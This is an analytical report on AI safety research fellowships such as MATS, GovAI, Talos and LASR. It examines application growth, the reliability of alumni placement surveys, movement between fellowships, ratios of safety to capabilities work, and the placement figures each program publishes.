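Kidd estimates that applications to MATS grow by 40% to 70% a year, while the field grows by about 25%. The counts of completed applications suggest slightly slower growth of about 37% a year, from 1,184 in summer 2024 to 1,454 in summer 2025 and 2,210 in summer 2026. Some of the last increase may come from the apparent change in what MATS counts as completed. Winter rounds are smaller, so comparing a summer round with the next winter round can make interest seem to fall when it has not.

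Acceptance rates can fall without fewer people getting in, if each person applies to more programs. For example, 1,000 people might compete for places at ten fellowships with 30 places each. If each person applies to one fellowship and the applications are spread evenly, every program has 100 applicants and accepts 30%. If everyone applies to all ten, every program has 1,000 applicants and accepts 3%. In both cases, 300 of the 1,000 get a place. Multiple applications are common and getting easier to make. Astra accepts the same references and coding-test score as MATS, and yeedrag recommends reusing polished answers from the MATS form elsewhere.

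It is also uncertain whether the standard has risen. Kidd has argued that MATS fellows are improving, citing mentors' ratings and coding scores among other measures. In the MATS analysis, however, average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors may have come to expect more, in which case better fellows would receive the same scores.

The fall in MATS's admission rate since 2022 is too large to be fully explained away, and a newcomer who would have got in then could well be rejected now. For the past two years, the evidence does not show whether Pivotal or its reader is right. To settle that, someone would need to count how many different people apply to at least one fellowship in a year and how many of them get a place. This may become possible, because *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* reports that a database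 of applicants that organisations could share is in development.

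## After a research fellowship: what MATS alumni do

Most MATS fellows stay on after the 12-week program. MATS reported in autumn 2025 that 75 of the 98 fellows in that summer's round continued into a six-month extension. Most fellows therefore look for a job, return to a PhD or live on grants only after the extension ends, so a count of jobs taken straight after the initial program would leave them out.

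MATS has published outcome figures several times since 2024. Depending on the source, 61%, 78% or 80% of alumni work on AI safety. These percentages cover different groups and use different definitions. The 61% and 78% figures also come from surveys that at least half of the alumni did not answer.

### The 2024 survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) answered, which implies about 157 alumni. Some had finished two years earlier and others only about six months earlier. The counts below are calculated from MATS's percentages. The last column gives worst-case bounds, which assume that either none or all of the non-respondents had the outcome.

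| Current work | Respondents | Share of respondents | Possible share of all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment or control | 35 | 49% | 22–76% |
| Independent alignment research | 21 | 29% | 13–67% |
| Either of these | 56 | 78% | 36–90% |
| Working or interning on capabilities | 1 | 1.4% | 1–55% |

("Control" means methods for using AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm.)

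MATS's headline figure is that 78% of the alumni who responded were doing safety research. Because some alumni did not respond, the share of all alumni doing so could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%, or from 36% to 78% if non-respondents were no more likely than respondents to be doing safety research.

The 78% also rests on a broad definition of working in the field, which counts someone on a three-month internship the same as someone with a permanent job. More than a third of the 56 were independent researchers, some of them by choice. One respondent had about ten project ideas to pursue alone, while another had been applying for safety positions "for years" and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Excluding independent researchers lowers the rate to 49% of respondents, and to between 22% and 76% of all alumni.

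About 15 respondents chose neither a safety category nor capabilities. MATS does not break this group down, but it quotes job descriptions from some alumni who might belong to it. One was a postdoctoral researcher on other topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Another had gone back to a PhD and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a project there, so they could reasonably have ticked a safety category or none. A third had moved on to a project at AI Safety Camp, a much less selective program.

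Since the program, 54% of respondents to the MATS survey (39 people) had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. If all 39 gave details, that is about 25 people, or 35% of respondents. The 64% excludes alumni who applied but didn't get an interview or didn't get past the first one, so it isn't the success rate for all alumni who look for work.

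### Five months after the 2024 extension

A follow-up of the spring 2024 extension is smaller but gives a franker account of people who struggled. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 fellows who applied to stay on from April to July. Applicants needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Coefficient Giving. All 36 worked full-time and none left early. MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of them about five months after the extension ended.

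Eleven of the 18 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) had no paid position. With half the cohort missing, the full-time share for all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

| Situation about five months later | People | Share of the 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 6 | 33% |
| PhD | 4 | 22% |
| Job at an established organisation | 3 | 17% |
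| Co-founded a safety organisation | 1 | 6% |
| Building skills in industry, outside AI safety | 1 | 6% |
| No paid position | 3 | 17% |

MATS puts only 6% at technical safety organisations in its summary, but about 17% at established organisations in the body of the report. The six groups in the table add up to exactly 18 if three people had jobs at established organisations, and MATS mentions that one person had joined a frontier lab (a company building the most capable AI models) in a technical role unrelated to safety. Perhaps only one of the three was at a technical safety organisation, in which case both figures are right.

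Very few of the eleven people (61%) counted as "working full-time on AI safety" at the end of 2024 had jobs. The independent researchers, the co-founder and the three people at established organisations come to ten, so at least one of the eleven must have been a PhD student. Most of the group was living on grants or savings, or studying.

Most of these fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. In a survey of 16 fellows at the end of the extension, most worried that they lacked technical experience, such as the three to five years of engineering that some labs ask for. Many from outside the US worried about visas. MATS called the three unemployed alumni "a partial failure of our offboarding processes" and planned more career coaching, though it also noted that the field had fewer positions than interested researchers.

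Five months is a short follow-up, and some of these people have surely found jobs since. Their outcomes are still a useful check on how quickly a fellowship leads to employment, because the sample was favourable. All 18 had got into MATS, impressed a mentor, raised their own money and then had four more months to produce research.

### The 80% figure

In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had had 446 fellows and that 80% of them had "gone on to get permanent jobs in AI safety". He added that about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity, and that some of the 80% were independent researchers on grants, which he considered fine. A research grant that runs out after a year is not a permanent job in the usual sense, so the 80% claim is too strong even by Kidd's own account.

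The denominator of the 80% figure is probably wrong as well. In its autumn 2025 call for applicants, MATS applied the figure only to "alumni who graduated before 2025". Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, repeated that limit in a recruitment email for summer 2026. But in another call for the same round, posted on a forum, MATS left out the limit and described "about 80% of alumni" as working directly in AI safety or security.

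Eighty percent of 446 is 357 people. The 446 appear to include the 98 fellows from summer 2025, and most of the 75 who stayed for the extension must still have been in it in January. If none of those 75 had a permanent job yet, 357 of the other 371 fellows (96%) must have had one, which is very hard to believe. Kidd was much more likely quoting the rate for earlier alumni without saying so.

Excluding the summer 2025 fellows leaves at most 348 people who graduated before 2025. The true number is lower, since fellows from the winter 2024–25 round also graduated after 2024. Applying MATS's figure to 348 people gives at most about 278 working in AI safety or security, not 357.

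MATS has not published how it arrived at 80%, but it probably looked people up. When a reader asked about employers in 2024, MATS replied that it was researching where each alumnus had gone, because the survey data were incomplete but the information was "usually publicly available". Searching for every alumnus would be much better than relying on a survey with a 46% response rate, but readers would still need to know how many people MATS could not find, and how it counted them and the PhD students.

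MATS wrote in its 2025 call that the 80% included more than 200 people at organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND and Redwood Research. If they all graduated before 2025, as the wording implies, they make up at least 57% of pre-2025 alumni (200 of at most 348). This is the best available estimate of the share of MATS alumni who end up with a safety employer, though it depends entirely on MATS's unpublished classification. It is higher than the 49% who were working or interning in the field in the 2024 survey. The difference would make sense if independent researchers found jobs over time and the field kept hiring.

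The 80% figure fits the older surveys, falling within the 2024 survey's range of 36–90% and just within the extension's 31–81%. This is only weak support for it, because almost any figure would have fit. MATS does not appear to have released a newer figure. In November 2026, its alumni page had testimonials but no placement rate.

The careers of some people on that page show how much measured outcomes depend on the timing of a survey. Johannes, a fellow in summer 2022, began a PhD after MATS and moved to Anthropic in 2024 to work on alignment. Thomas, from the same round, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found an advocacy organisation and is now a researcher at the AI Futures Project. Another alumnus used to work at the AI Security Institute and is looking for a new role. A survey a year after the program could have counted Johannes as a student, and one taken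 today could count the alumnus looking for work as a drop-off.

### The 2025 alumni survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, from people in every cohort since the first. The results appear in the same working notes as the summer 2026 admissions figures. They are not a reliable basis for estimating how many alumni work in safety.

One reason is that alumni chose whether to take part, and MATS describes the sample as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni". Roughly 28% of the approximately 450 alumni responded, so the worst-case bounds on any result would be about 72 percentage points apart. The table of outcomes covers 106 of the 123 respondents and splits them into nine cohorts of 4 to 20 people.

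The more serious problem is that the results contradict each other. In the table, the share working at an AI safety organisation is between 83% and 100% in every cohort, but the written summary gives "50–80%+". The notes don't explain the difference.

The table also has a column for frontier labs, with values from 50% to 100%. In the cohort labelled 8.1, it puts 94% of the 18 respondents at a safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab. When MATS sent the survey, these people were in the extension of the summer 2025 program or about to start it, so they can't all have been working at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. The nine cohorts have 106 respondents, but the two columns add up to about 187, so at least 81 people would have to belong in both. Some overlap is reasonable, since a safety team at Anthropic might fit either description, but this much suggests that the columns measure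 something other than current employers. Perhaps they include past affiliations, or the organisations where people's mentors worked.

The survey's coding is in doubt, so its employment columns can't serve even as an upper bound on MATS's impact, despite the recommendation in the notes to treat the survey as one. That recommendation would be sensible if the sample were biased but the coding were sound.

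### What alumni say MATS changed

In both surveys, alumni described how MATS had helped them. Their answers are guesses about what would have happened without the program, but they suggest how a fellowship might lead to a job.

In 2024, MATS asked alumni who had got past a first interview what the program had contributed. It had improved the research or technical skills of 49% and given 38% "legible career capital", meaning achievements an employer can easily recognise. For 8% it had made no difference. In 2025, the most common answers were similar:

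| What MATS contributed, 2025 survey | Respondents |
|---|---|
| More research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skill was the most common single answer in the 2025 survey, although the survey's notes say that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that people named skills less often. The notes are right only if one counts the résumé, connections and references together as help with getting noticed, which gives 75 mentions against 32 for skill. Respondents could apparently give several answers, so the 75 mentions may come from far fewer people. The difference between getting noticed and gaining skill matters to employers and funders because a program that mostly makes good researchers easier to spot improves hiring, but adds less to the field's ability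 than one that makes people better at research.

Alumni valued their peers at least as much as their mentors. In 2024, 82% called their peers either the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator there, while 15% had made no useful connections of the kinds MATS asked about. On the MATS alumni page, Marius Hobbhahn says that the founders of an organisation need to know and trust one another, and that the program let him and his future colleagues watch each other work without committing to anything.

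Hobbhahn's company, Apollo Research, is the clearest case of a founder crediting MATS with an outcome that would not have happened otherwise. The founders of Cadenza Labs thought the same was probably true of theirs. A founder of Timaeus, which studies how AI models develop during training, wrote in an answer published by MATS that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later.

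The figures on publications are harder to interpret. In the 2024 survey, 68% of respondents had published alignment research during or since MATS, most often as a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people in the field discuss their work. MATS reports that 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. These two answers should be reported separately, because someone who was fairly confident of publishing anyway could still tick "possibly". Only 8% thought MATS had made the quality of their work "much higher", and 10% thought it had brought publication forward by more than six months.

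MATS also asked whether the program had made any outcome worse, and many respondents answered no. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their previous job, and another had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving for a while. One left feeling that they did not belong in the AI safety community and became less involved. Another, who would count as a success in a placement rate, would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and was unsure whether the change was for the better.

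MATS produced all of these figures about itself. Commenting on Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp, Kidd wrote that an independent analysis by a capable team is "obviously to be preferred over an internal" one, and that preference applies equally to MATS.

### Alumni who do capabilities work

Some people trained in AI safety go on to make AI systems more powerful. In 2023, MATS listed this among several "real and important concerns" about programs that try to grow the field quickly. If alumni who do this work bring dangerous AI closer, they could offset some of the good that other alumni do, and a conversion rate would not measure that harm.

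MATS first reported that 7% of respondents to the 2024 survey were working on capabilities, then corrected this to 1.4%. The 7% was five people. Two were outside the survey's scope because they had not finished the program before winter 2023–24, and two others answered in September 2024, too late for the main analysis. That left one person out of 72. Adding the two late responses gives 3 of 74, or 4%, but MATS says it would be misleading to add only the late respondents who work on capabilities, since several others also answered late.

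The three descriptions show how unclear the category is. One person was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which does the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their work as "alignment and pretraining" at the same company. The third was working on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Alumni on the safety teams of frontier labs generally chose the alignment category, though some also ticked capabilities. The survey recorded how people saw their own jobs, so two colleagues doing similar work could have given different answers.

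Kidd doubts that anyone can cleanly separate safety work from capabilities work. In the Cognitive Revolution interview he said that "all safety work is capabilities work", and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make models safer, but it also made them far more useful, which helped to bring about ChatGPT and the investment that followed. Kidd is undecided about whether it sped up capabilities too much. He thinks somebody else would soon have developed it, and that more capable models have since made important safety research possible.

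A later figure from MATS suggests that a larger share of alumni work on capabilities than the 2024 survey found. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, who calls MATS fellows "our alumni", reports that MATS's career data show a ratio of 8 to 1 between safety and capabilities roles. In the 2024 survey the ratio was 35 to 1, or 56 to 1 with independent researchers included. If the 8 to 1 ratio covers the same people as the 80% figure, about 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on capabilities. MATS has not published the underlying data, so it is unclear whether alumni have moved towards capabilities or MATS has classified them more strictly than they classified themselves.

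Another commenter argued that even a much worse ratio would be acceptable, because so few people work on safety. In their invented example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and MATS sends 500 more people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then improves from 10:1 to 7:1. With the reported split, 450 alumni would increase the number of safety researchers by 400 (40%) and the number of capabilities researchers by 50 (0.5%).

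This argument assumes that the ratio is what matters. Suppose instead that each safety researcher does an amount of good *b* and each capabilities researcher an amount of harm *h*. At 8 to 1, the alumni do more good than harm if

8*b* > *h*

so the program comes out behind only if one capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as one safety researcher does good. The commenter from MATS puts the break-even point much further away, at one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers, though they consider 1 in 10 a reasonable view too. By either estimate, 8 to 1 is comfortably on the right side. These are guesses about typical researchers, however, and MATS selects people who are anything but typical. An exceptionally able engineer on a pretraining team could do more to speed up AI than the average hire. On the other hand, some of the alumni now doing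 capabilities work would have done it without MATS.

The more fundamental objection is to the value of *b*. One participant in the discussion argued that much alignment research makes current models behave well without solving the problem for far more capable ones. If companies then release stronger models sooner because the existing ones seem safe, the research could do net harm. The people doing it would belong on the capabilities side of the ratio, and if they held five of every eight safety jobs, 8 to 1 would become 3 to 6. The participant no longer believes the most extreme version of this argument, but thinks MATS concentrates on making current systems safe enough for development to continue and gives too little attention to the harder problems later, though they say this may not be a mistake.

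Kidd replies that safety research can hardly avoid helping capabilities. He considers it very difficult to keep the two apart, because a trusted team would have to work in secret with enormous resources until it was ready to deploy a safe system. He expects commercial pressure to keep driving AI forward in any case, and argues that companies are more likely to use safety methods if they are cheaper. This is a reasonable case for doing safety research, but it does not show that every kind is worth its side effects.

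A critic argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of earlier efforts to draw people into the field, those efforts have probably done more harm than good. The grantmaker who wrote the essay replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it with the whole movement concerned about AI risk. Without that movement, she thinks, the world would have gained little time and would be facing the risks "more blindly". She also expects today's programs to speed up AI much less than earlier ones may have done, because so much money and talent now enters the industry for other reasons. For MATS, this last point is the strongest part of her reply, because fifty people are a small addition to an industry of this size.

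A third commenter was more critical of lab jobs in general, and considered it "a plus not a minus" if recent recruitment produced few new lab employees. This commenter judges programs by whether they place people where incentives favour building more powerful AI or where incentives favour helping others understand what is happening. By that standard, a job on a lab's safety team could count against MATS even if the person hired never works on capabilities.

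The 8 to 1 ratio can't settle that disagreement because it groups people by role, not employer. The count of more than 200 alumni at named organisations can't settle it either, because it combines frontier labs with nonprofits and a government institute. The reader who asked about employers in 2024 wanted to know what share of alumni had gone to work at the labs in any role. MATS promised to publish its findings separately but does not appear to have released a breakdown.

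## Other fellowships: 647 public profiles and the programs' own placement figures

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the main source on how people move between programs, which MATS's figures can't show because MATS follows only its own alumni. Clay analyzed 647 LinkedIn profiles by hand, from nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job.

The nine programs include MATS, ERA and Pivotal. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Talos Network work on policy. The other three are Apart Labs, Tarbell, which trains journalists, and PIBBSS, which looks for PhD-level researchers.

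### Movement between fellowships

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) listed at least one other fellowship. Eighty did one before the fellowship Clay studied, and 72 did one afterwards.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 15 (12.7%) | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| Pivotal | 67 | 8 (11.9%) | 10 (14.9%) |
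| Talos | 62 | 11 (17.7%) | 12 (19.4%) |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 6 (11.5%) | 9 (17.3%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| Tarbell | 21 | 1 (4.8%) | 0 |
| IAPS | 12 | 4 (33.3%) | 0 |
| All nine | 647 | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

(The rows add up to 665, presumably because some people appear under two fellowships.)

MATS fellows were about twice as likely to have done another fellowship before MATS as after it, while ERA fellows more often did one afterwards. Clay concludes that ERA feeds people into other fellowships, which surprised him because he considers it about as prestigious and competitive as most of the nine. Later fellowships were more common among ERA fellows (20.2%) than MATS fellows (6.9%), and the difference is too large to put down to chance. The difference in earlier fellowships could easily be chance, since only eight ERA fellows had done one. Part of the contrast may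 be because MATS keeps most of its fellows for a six-month extension, so they can get nine months of research from one program.

The figures in the "after" column are probably all too low, because Clay included people who were still in a fellowship when he collected the profiles and had not yet had the chance to start another.

Clay also counted direct moves between pairs of programs, in either direction. MATS had 13 moves with SPAR, nine with AI Safety Camp and seven with ARENA. GovAI had 13 with ERA, nine with IAPS and seven with Talos. GovAI has about half as many profiles as MATS, so people seem to move between the policy fellowships at a higher rate than between the technical programs.

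These counts don't fully match the table. There are nine moves between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS profiles list any other fellowship. Clay may have filed most people under a single fellowship, in which case someone who did both IAPS and GovAI would appear only in the GovAI row. The links are therefore a better guide to which programs share people than to how many people they share, and the percentages for the smaller programs deserve little weight.

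### A ladder with most of the rungs missing

In Clay's data, 85% of MATS fellows list no earlier fellowship, which suggests that most did not come through a program like SPAR or ARENA. The 29 moves between MATS and SPAR, AI Safety Camp or ARENA involve at most 13% of the MATS profiles, and some of those people may have gone to the other program after MATS. Clay infers that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the "standard fellowship stream".

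That is probably right, but LinkedIn data overstates it. Clay warns that people are much less likely to list junior or less competitive programs. Someone with MATS on their profile has little reason to add a part-time project from a year earlier, and a profile has limited room for three-month entries. Because Clay was counting fellowships, reading courses like BlueDot's are presumably missing from the data even when people list them.

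Many fellows would have to be leaving earlier programs off their profiles, though, for most MATS fellows to have done one. Even if only one in three of those who had done an earlier program listed it, the true share would be about 45%. MATS could have settled the question from its application forms, but a bug spoiled the answers about specific programs in 2026.

Clay thinks it "doesn't feel enormously efficient" for more than 10% of people to do a second fellowship after one that should have prepared them for a job. Several readers were less worried. One described a fellowship as money and mentorship for changing career, which might take some people three months and others six. Another compared doing a second fellowship to doing several internships before graduating, and reported that on average about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before. A third wondered how many people come back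 mainly for the stipend and would be better served by a research grant.

The dataset can't show who is right, because it doesn't record whether people who did two fellowships had looked for a job in between. Some programs regard a further fellowship as a good result. *Applications open Pivotal 2025 Q3 Research Fellowship* lists fellowships at MATS, IAPS and GovAI alongside jobs among the things past fellows went on to do.

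### Who is missing from the profiles

Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he estimates that they make up a third to a half of all alumni. The programs' own totals roughly bear this out:

| Fellowship | Profiles Clay found | Alumni the program reports | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 446 | 49% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 129 | 52% |
| ERA | 84 | over 200 | at most 42% |
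| Talos | 62 | 83 | 75% |

The coverage figures are approximate, since the totals date from different months and Clay's profiles include current participants.

One reader suspected that the gap between the 218 MATS profiles and the 446 alumni biases the results. The missing alumni might have left the field and not list MATS because it no longer means much to their employers. Or they might be senior enough to have removed MATS from their profiles, for instance to get fewer messages from strangers. The reader thought the first explanation was more likely, which is plausible. This bias would matter most for Clay's other finding, on how many alumni are still in the field.

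### The estimate that 80% still work in AI safety

Clay reports that around 80% of the alumni now work in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. This figure is much less reliable than the counts of fellowships. He produced it quickly during a summer research project, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment to decide who qualified, and he calls it "directional".

Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, and told a reader who asked that he had been "eyeballing it a bit". That reader was very surprised the share was so high, and another was surprised too. Clay pointed out that MATS had found a very similar share among its own alumni, but agreed that it would be surprising if every fellowship retained people as well as MATS does.

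The agreement with MATS's own figure is weak support, because a third of the profiles are from MATS and MATS has not published how it arrived at that figure. Both figures could be too high for similar reasons, such as counting PhD students generously.

Even if Clay classified every profile correctly, the 80% would describe only people who chose to list the fellowship. If the profiles cover half of all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, and if they cover a third, it could be anywhere from 27% to 93%. It is probably below 80%, because people who have left the field have less reason to list an AI safety fellowship, but we can't tell from the profiles how far below.

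Another reader asked what proportion work for frontier labs, at which companies and in which roles, and called this the critical unanswered question. Clay estimated in the summer that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs, excluding anyone explicitly on a safety team. With 80% in safety work, that is about 18 people in safety for each person in another role at a frontier lab, compared with the 8 to 1 ratio of safety to capabilities roles reported for MATS.

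The two ratios measure different things. Clay's 30 could include lawyers and policy staff, who don't do capabilities work, and safety researchers whose job titles don't mention safety, but he left out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. He offered to look again if the details mattered, and the reader replied that a breakdown by company and role would be informative.

### What the programs report

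The programs know who their alumni are, so they could produce better placement data than a LinkedIn search does. But most publish only a single percentage with little explanation or a list of employers.

| Program | Date of figure | Share reported | Denominator | Follow-up time | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows | 2026 | over 35% | Past cohorts, number not stated | Not stated | Full-time safety work at Anthropic |
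| Astra | 2026 | 80% or "over 80%" | First cohort, size not stated | About two years or more | Full-time AI safety role |
| LASR Labs | 2026 | 90% | Previous cohorts, number not stated | Not stated | Work in AI safety or security, apparently including PhDs |
| Pivotal | 2026 | None | 129 alumni | Not stated | Examples of destinations |
| ERA | Undated | None | Over 200 fellows | Not stated | Selected names |
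| GovAI | Early 2026 | about 60% | Alumni, number not stated | One year | Longer-term role in AI governance |
| Talos | About late 2025 | 70% (58 people) | 83 alumni, 2022–2025 | Not stated, varies by cohort | Role "directly contributing" to AI policy and safety |
| Horizon | July 2026 | over 90% | Alumni, number not stated | Not stated | Full-time role in policy or government |

GovAI's figure is the most useful of these, although it is one of the lowest. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of alumni had "settled into a longer-term role in AI governance" a year after their fellowship. GovAI is the only one of the eight to give a fixed follow-up time, and it reports that most of the remaining alumni were in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, which include AI safety outside governance. It has also built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers.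 GovAI does not give the number of people behind the 60%, but most of its 81 fellows from 2025 can't be among them, because a year had not passed since their fellowship.

LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London in which teams of three or four write a research paper, reports a much higher figure. According to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, 90% of alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". The 90% probably includes PhD students, since the next sentence mentions alumni doing safety research in PhD programs. "Gone on to" could also include someone who worked in the field for six months and then left.

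Different definitions alone could explain most of the gap between GovAI's and LASR's rates. If half of GovAI's remaining 40% were writing a safety-related PhD, holding a temporary post in the field or doing technical safety research, GovAI's rate would be 80% by what seems to be LASR's definition. LASR's figure may also be old, since it was already 90% in *LASR Labs Summer 2026 applications are open*. Neither call gives the number of alumni or the date of the count.

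Talos, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, is the only program here that publishes both the number of alumni placed and the number of alumni counted. Its fundraising appeal, *Support Talos AI Policy Placements*, reports that 58 of 83 alumni moved into relevant roles between 2022 and 2025. The 83 may not include all alumni, because the appeal also mentions an alumni network of over 100 people. The difference could be recent fellows whom Talos has not yet counted. If there were exactly 100 alumni and none of the other 17 had found a relevant role, the rate would be 58%.

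Pivotal publishes no placement rate. It names employers such as the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind, and mentions that some alumni began PhDs and a handful founded organisations. It does publish a rate for its funded extensions, which last up to six months, but describes that rate inconsistently. *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (Häberli and Tilman, 2025) reports that about 70% of recent fellows continued on an extension. Pivotal Research's job listing for the same round, *AI Safety Research Fellow / Senior Research Fellow*, instead gives 70% as the share of applicants for extensions who continued. If four in five fellows applied, 56% of all fellows would have continued. For the following cohort, Pivotal gave an acceptance rate of about 90%, which also excludes fellows who didn't apply.

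ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 people working to reduce risks from advanced AI, out of more than 200 fellows. ERA presents them as a selection, so 27 is a minimum and can't be used to calculate a placement rate. At least one entry is out of date. The list places Claire Dennis at GovAI, but her profile higher up on the same page places her at Microsoft.

### Programs that hire their own fellows

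Anthropic reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time on AI safety, and that it has supported "many more" to do safety work elsewhere. The 35% isn't directly comparable with LASR's 90% because it counts only people who joined one company. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows do safety work elsewhere, so the share who stay in the field is unknown, though it could well be above 80%.

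In a listing for its economics and policy fellowship, Anthropic says that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. The range presumably reflects differences between cohorts. In a group of 12, about the size planned for the pilot, the difference between 25% and 50% is three people.

The 35% figure is useful to applicants who want to work at Anthropic because it counts jobs at a named employer, and nobody has to judge whether a role is "impactful". As a measure of the program, it is limited because it depends on how many people Anthropic wants to hire. Anthropic runs the fellowship, supplies the mentors and watches each fellow work for four months before deciding whom to employ. If it stopped hiring next year, the rate would fall to zero even if the fellows were just as good. LASR and Pivotal have few jobs of their own to offer, so their alumni mostly have to persuade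 other employers to hire them.

Astra is somewhere in between. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says that many fellows are "expected to join organizations that are participating in Astra", and some mentors take part through their own companies' fellowships. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team immediately afterwards. Aryan Bhatt, who now mentors Astra fellows, worked with a Redwood Research mentor during the program and says this eventually led to a job there. For people like Chen, the fellowship was in effect a long trial for a particular job. That makes a high placement rate less surprising, though it may be an excellent way to hire.

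The Astra rate also covers only the first cohort. Constellation states that over 80% of that cohort "are now working" in full-time safety roles, while *Astra Fellowship* (bruce, 2026), a forum announcement of the next round, reports that 80% "landed" such roles after the program. Someone who found a safety job and left it would count under the second wording but not the first. *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program*, the call for that first cohort, still uses the name ARC Evals for METR, which dropped that name in late 2023. The graduates have therefore had roughly two years or more to find work, much longer than GovAI's alumni had when GovAI counted them.

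### Programs that pay for the post

Talos and Horizon place fellows with other organisations and pay for their time there. A Talos placement lasts about six months and costs around €20,000. The Centre for Future Generations, a host, confirms in *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* that Talos provides the money. A think tank commits much less by accepting a free researcher for half a year than by hiring someone from its own budget.

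Talos doesn't say whether its 58 successes include people in these placements. It names the Centre for European Policy Studies as both a placement host and a current employer of alumni, so the two groups could overlap. In an earlier appeal on the funding site Manifund, Talos mentioned 17 existing think-tank placements. If 17 of the 58 were still in posts that Talos was paying for, 41 of the 83 alumni (49%) would have a role funded by someone else. The overlap might be zero, which Talos could easily confirm.

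Talos says that placements greatly improve a fellow's chances of a lasting job, and that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022. Their return is a good sign that they find the fellows useful, though free labour would be attractive in any case. A commenter on the appeal asked whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risks than the people who would otherwise have been hired.

Horizon, which places specialists in US federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, reports the two stages separately. Horizon's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, a job advert, gives a "100% placement rate" for a program that has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. This rate covers placement in the fellowship posts themselves. Horizon pays the fellows' salaries, which in 2027 will be $78,000 for junior fellows and $130,000 or more for the rest. One would expect a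 rate near 100% when hosts get an experienced specialist for free.

The later outcome is more informative. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a copy of Horizon's call for applicants, states that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles after the fellowship ended. Horizon had stopped paying them by then, so this figure is much closer to an ordinary employment rate. But the fellowship covers biotechnology and other technologies as well as AI, and any full-time job in policy or government appears to count. Horizon would count an alumnus who advises a senator on vaccine manufacturing as a success, while GovAI would record the same person as having left for another field.

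## Combining the figures and checking them against the number of jobs

The published share of participants who go on to AI safety work ranges from under 10% to 90%, depending on the program. The programs admit different people, and they also differ in whom they counted, when they counted them and what they counted as success.

| Program | Rate | Denominator | Follow-up time | What counts | Response rate or coverage |
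|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | 36% | 342 people offered a place | About two years | "AI safety-motivated work", roughly full-time | Not published |
| BlueDot Impact, all courses | 25% | Graduates, number not stated | Six months | "Impactful roles" | Not published |
| ARENA, five cohorts | 15% | 143 finishers | None (last day) | Confirmed full-time safety job | Apparently everyone |
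| TARA, 2025 | 60% | 15 graduates | One year | Fellowship or safety role | 79% (15 of 19) |
| Kairos, including SPAR | 8% or less | Over 1,000 participants | Varies | Full-time job at a core safety organisation | Online search, coverage unknown |
| AI Safety Camp, three camps | 21% | 101 participants | Several years | First publication on AI | Arb looked up all 101 |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 respondents | About six months to two years | Safety work, including independent research | 46% |
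| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | 80% | At most 348 alumni | Varies | Work on AI safety or security | Not published |
| GovAI | About 60% | Alumni, number not stated | One year | Longer-term role in AI governance | Not published |
| Talos | 70% | 83 alumni | Varies | Role in AI policy and safety | Not published |
| LASR Labs | 90% | Previous cohorts | Not stated | Work in AI safety or security | Not published |
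| Anthropic Fellows | Over 35% | Past cohorts | Not stated | Full-time safety work at Anthropic | Not published |
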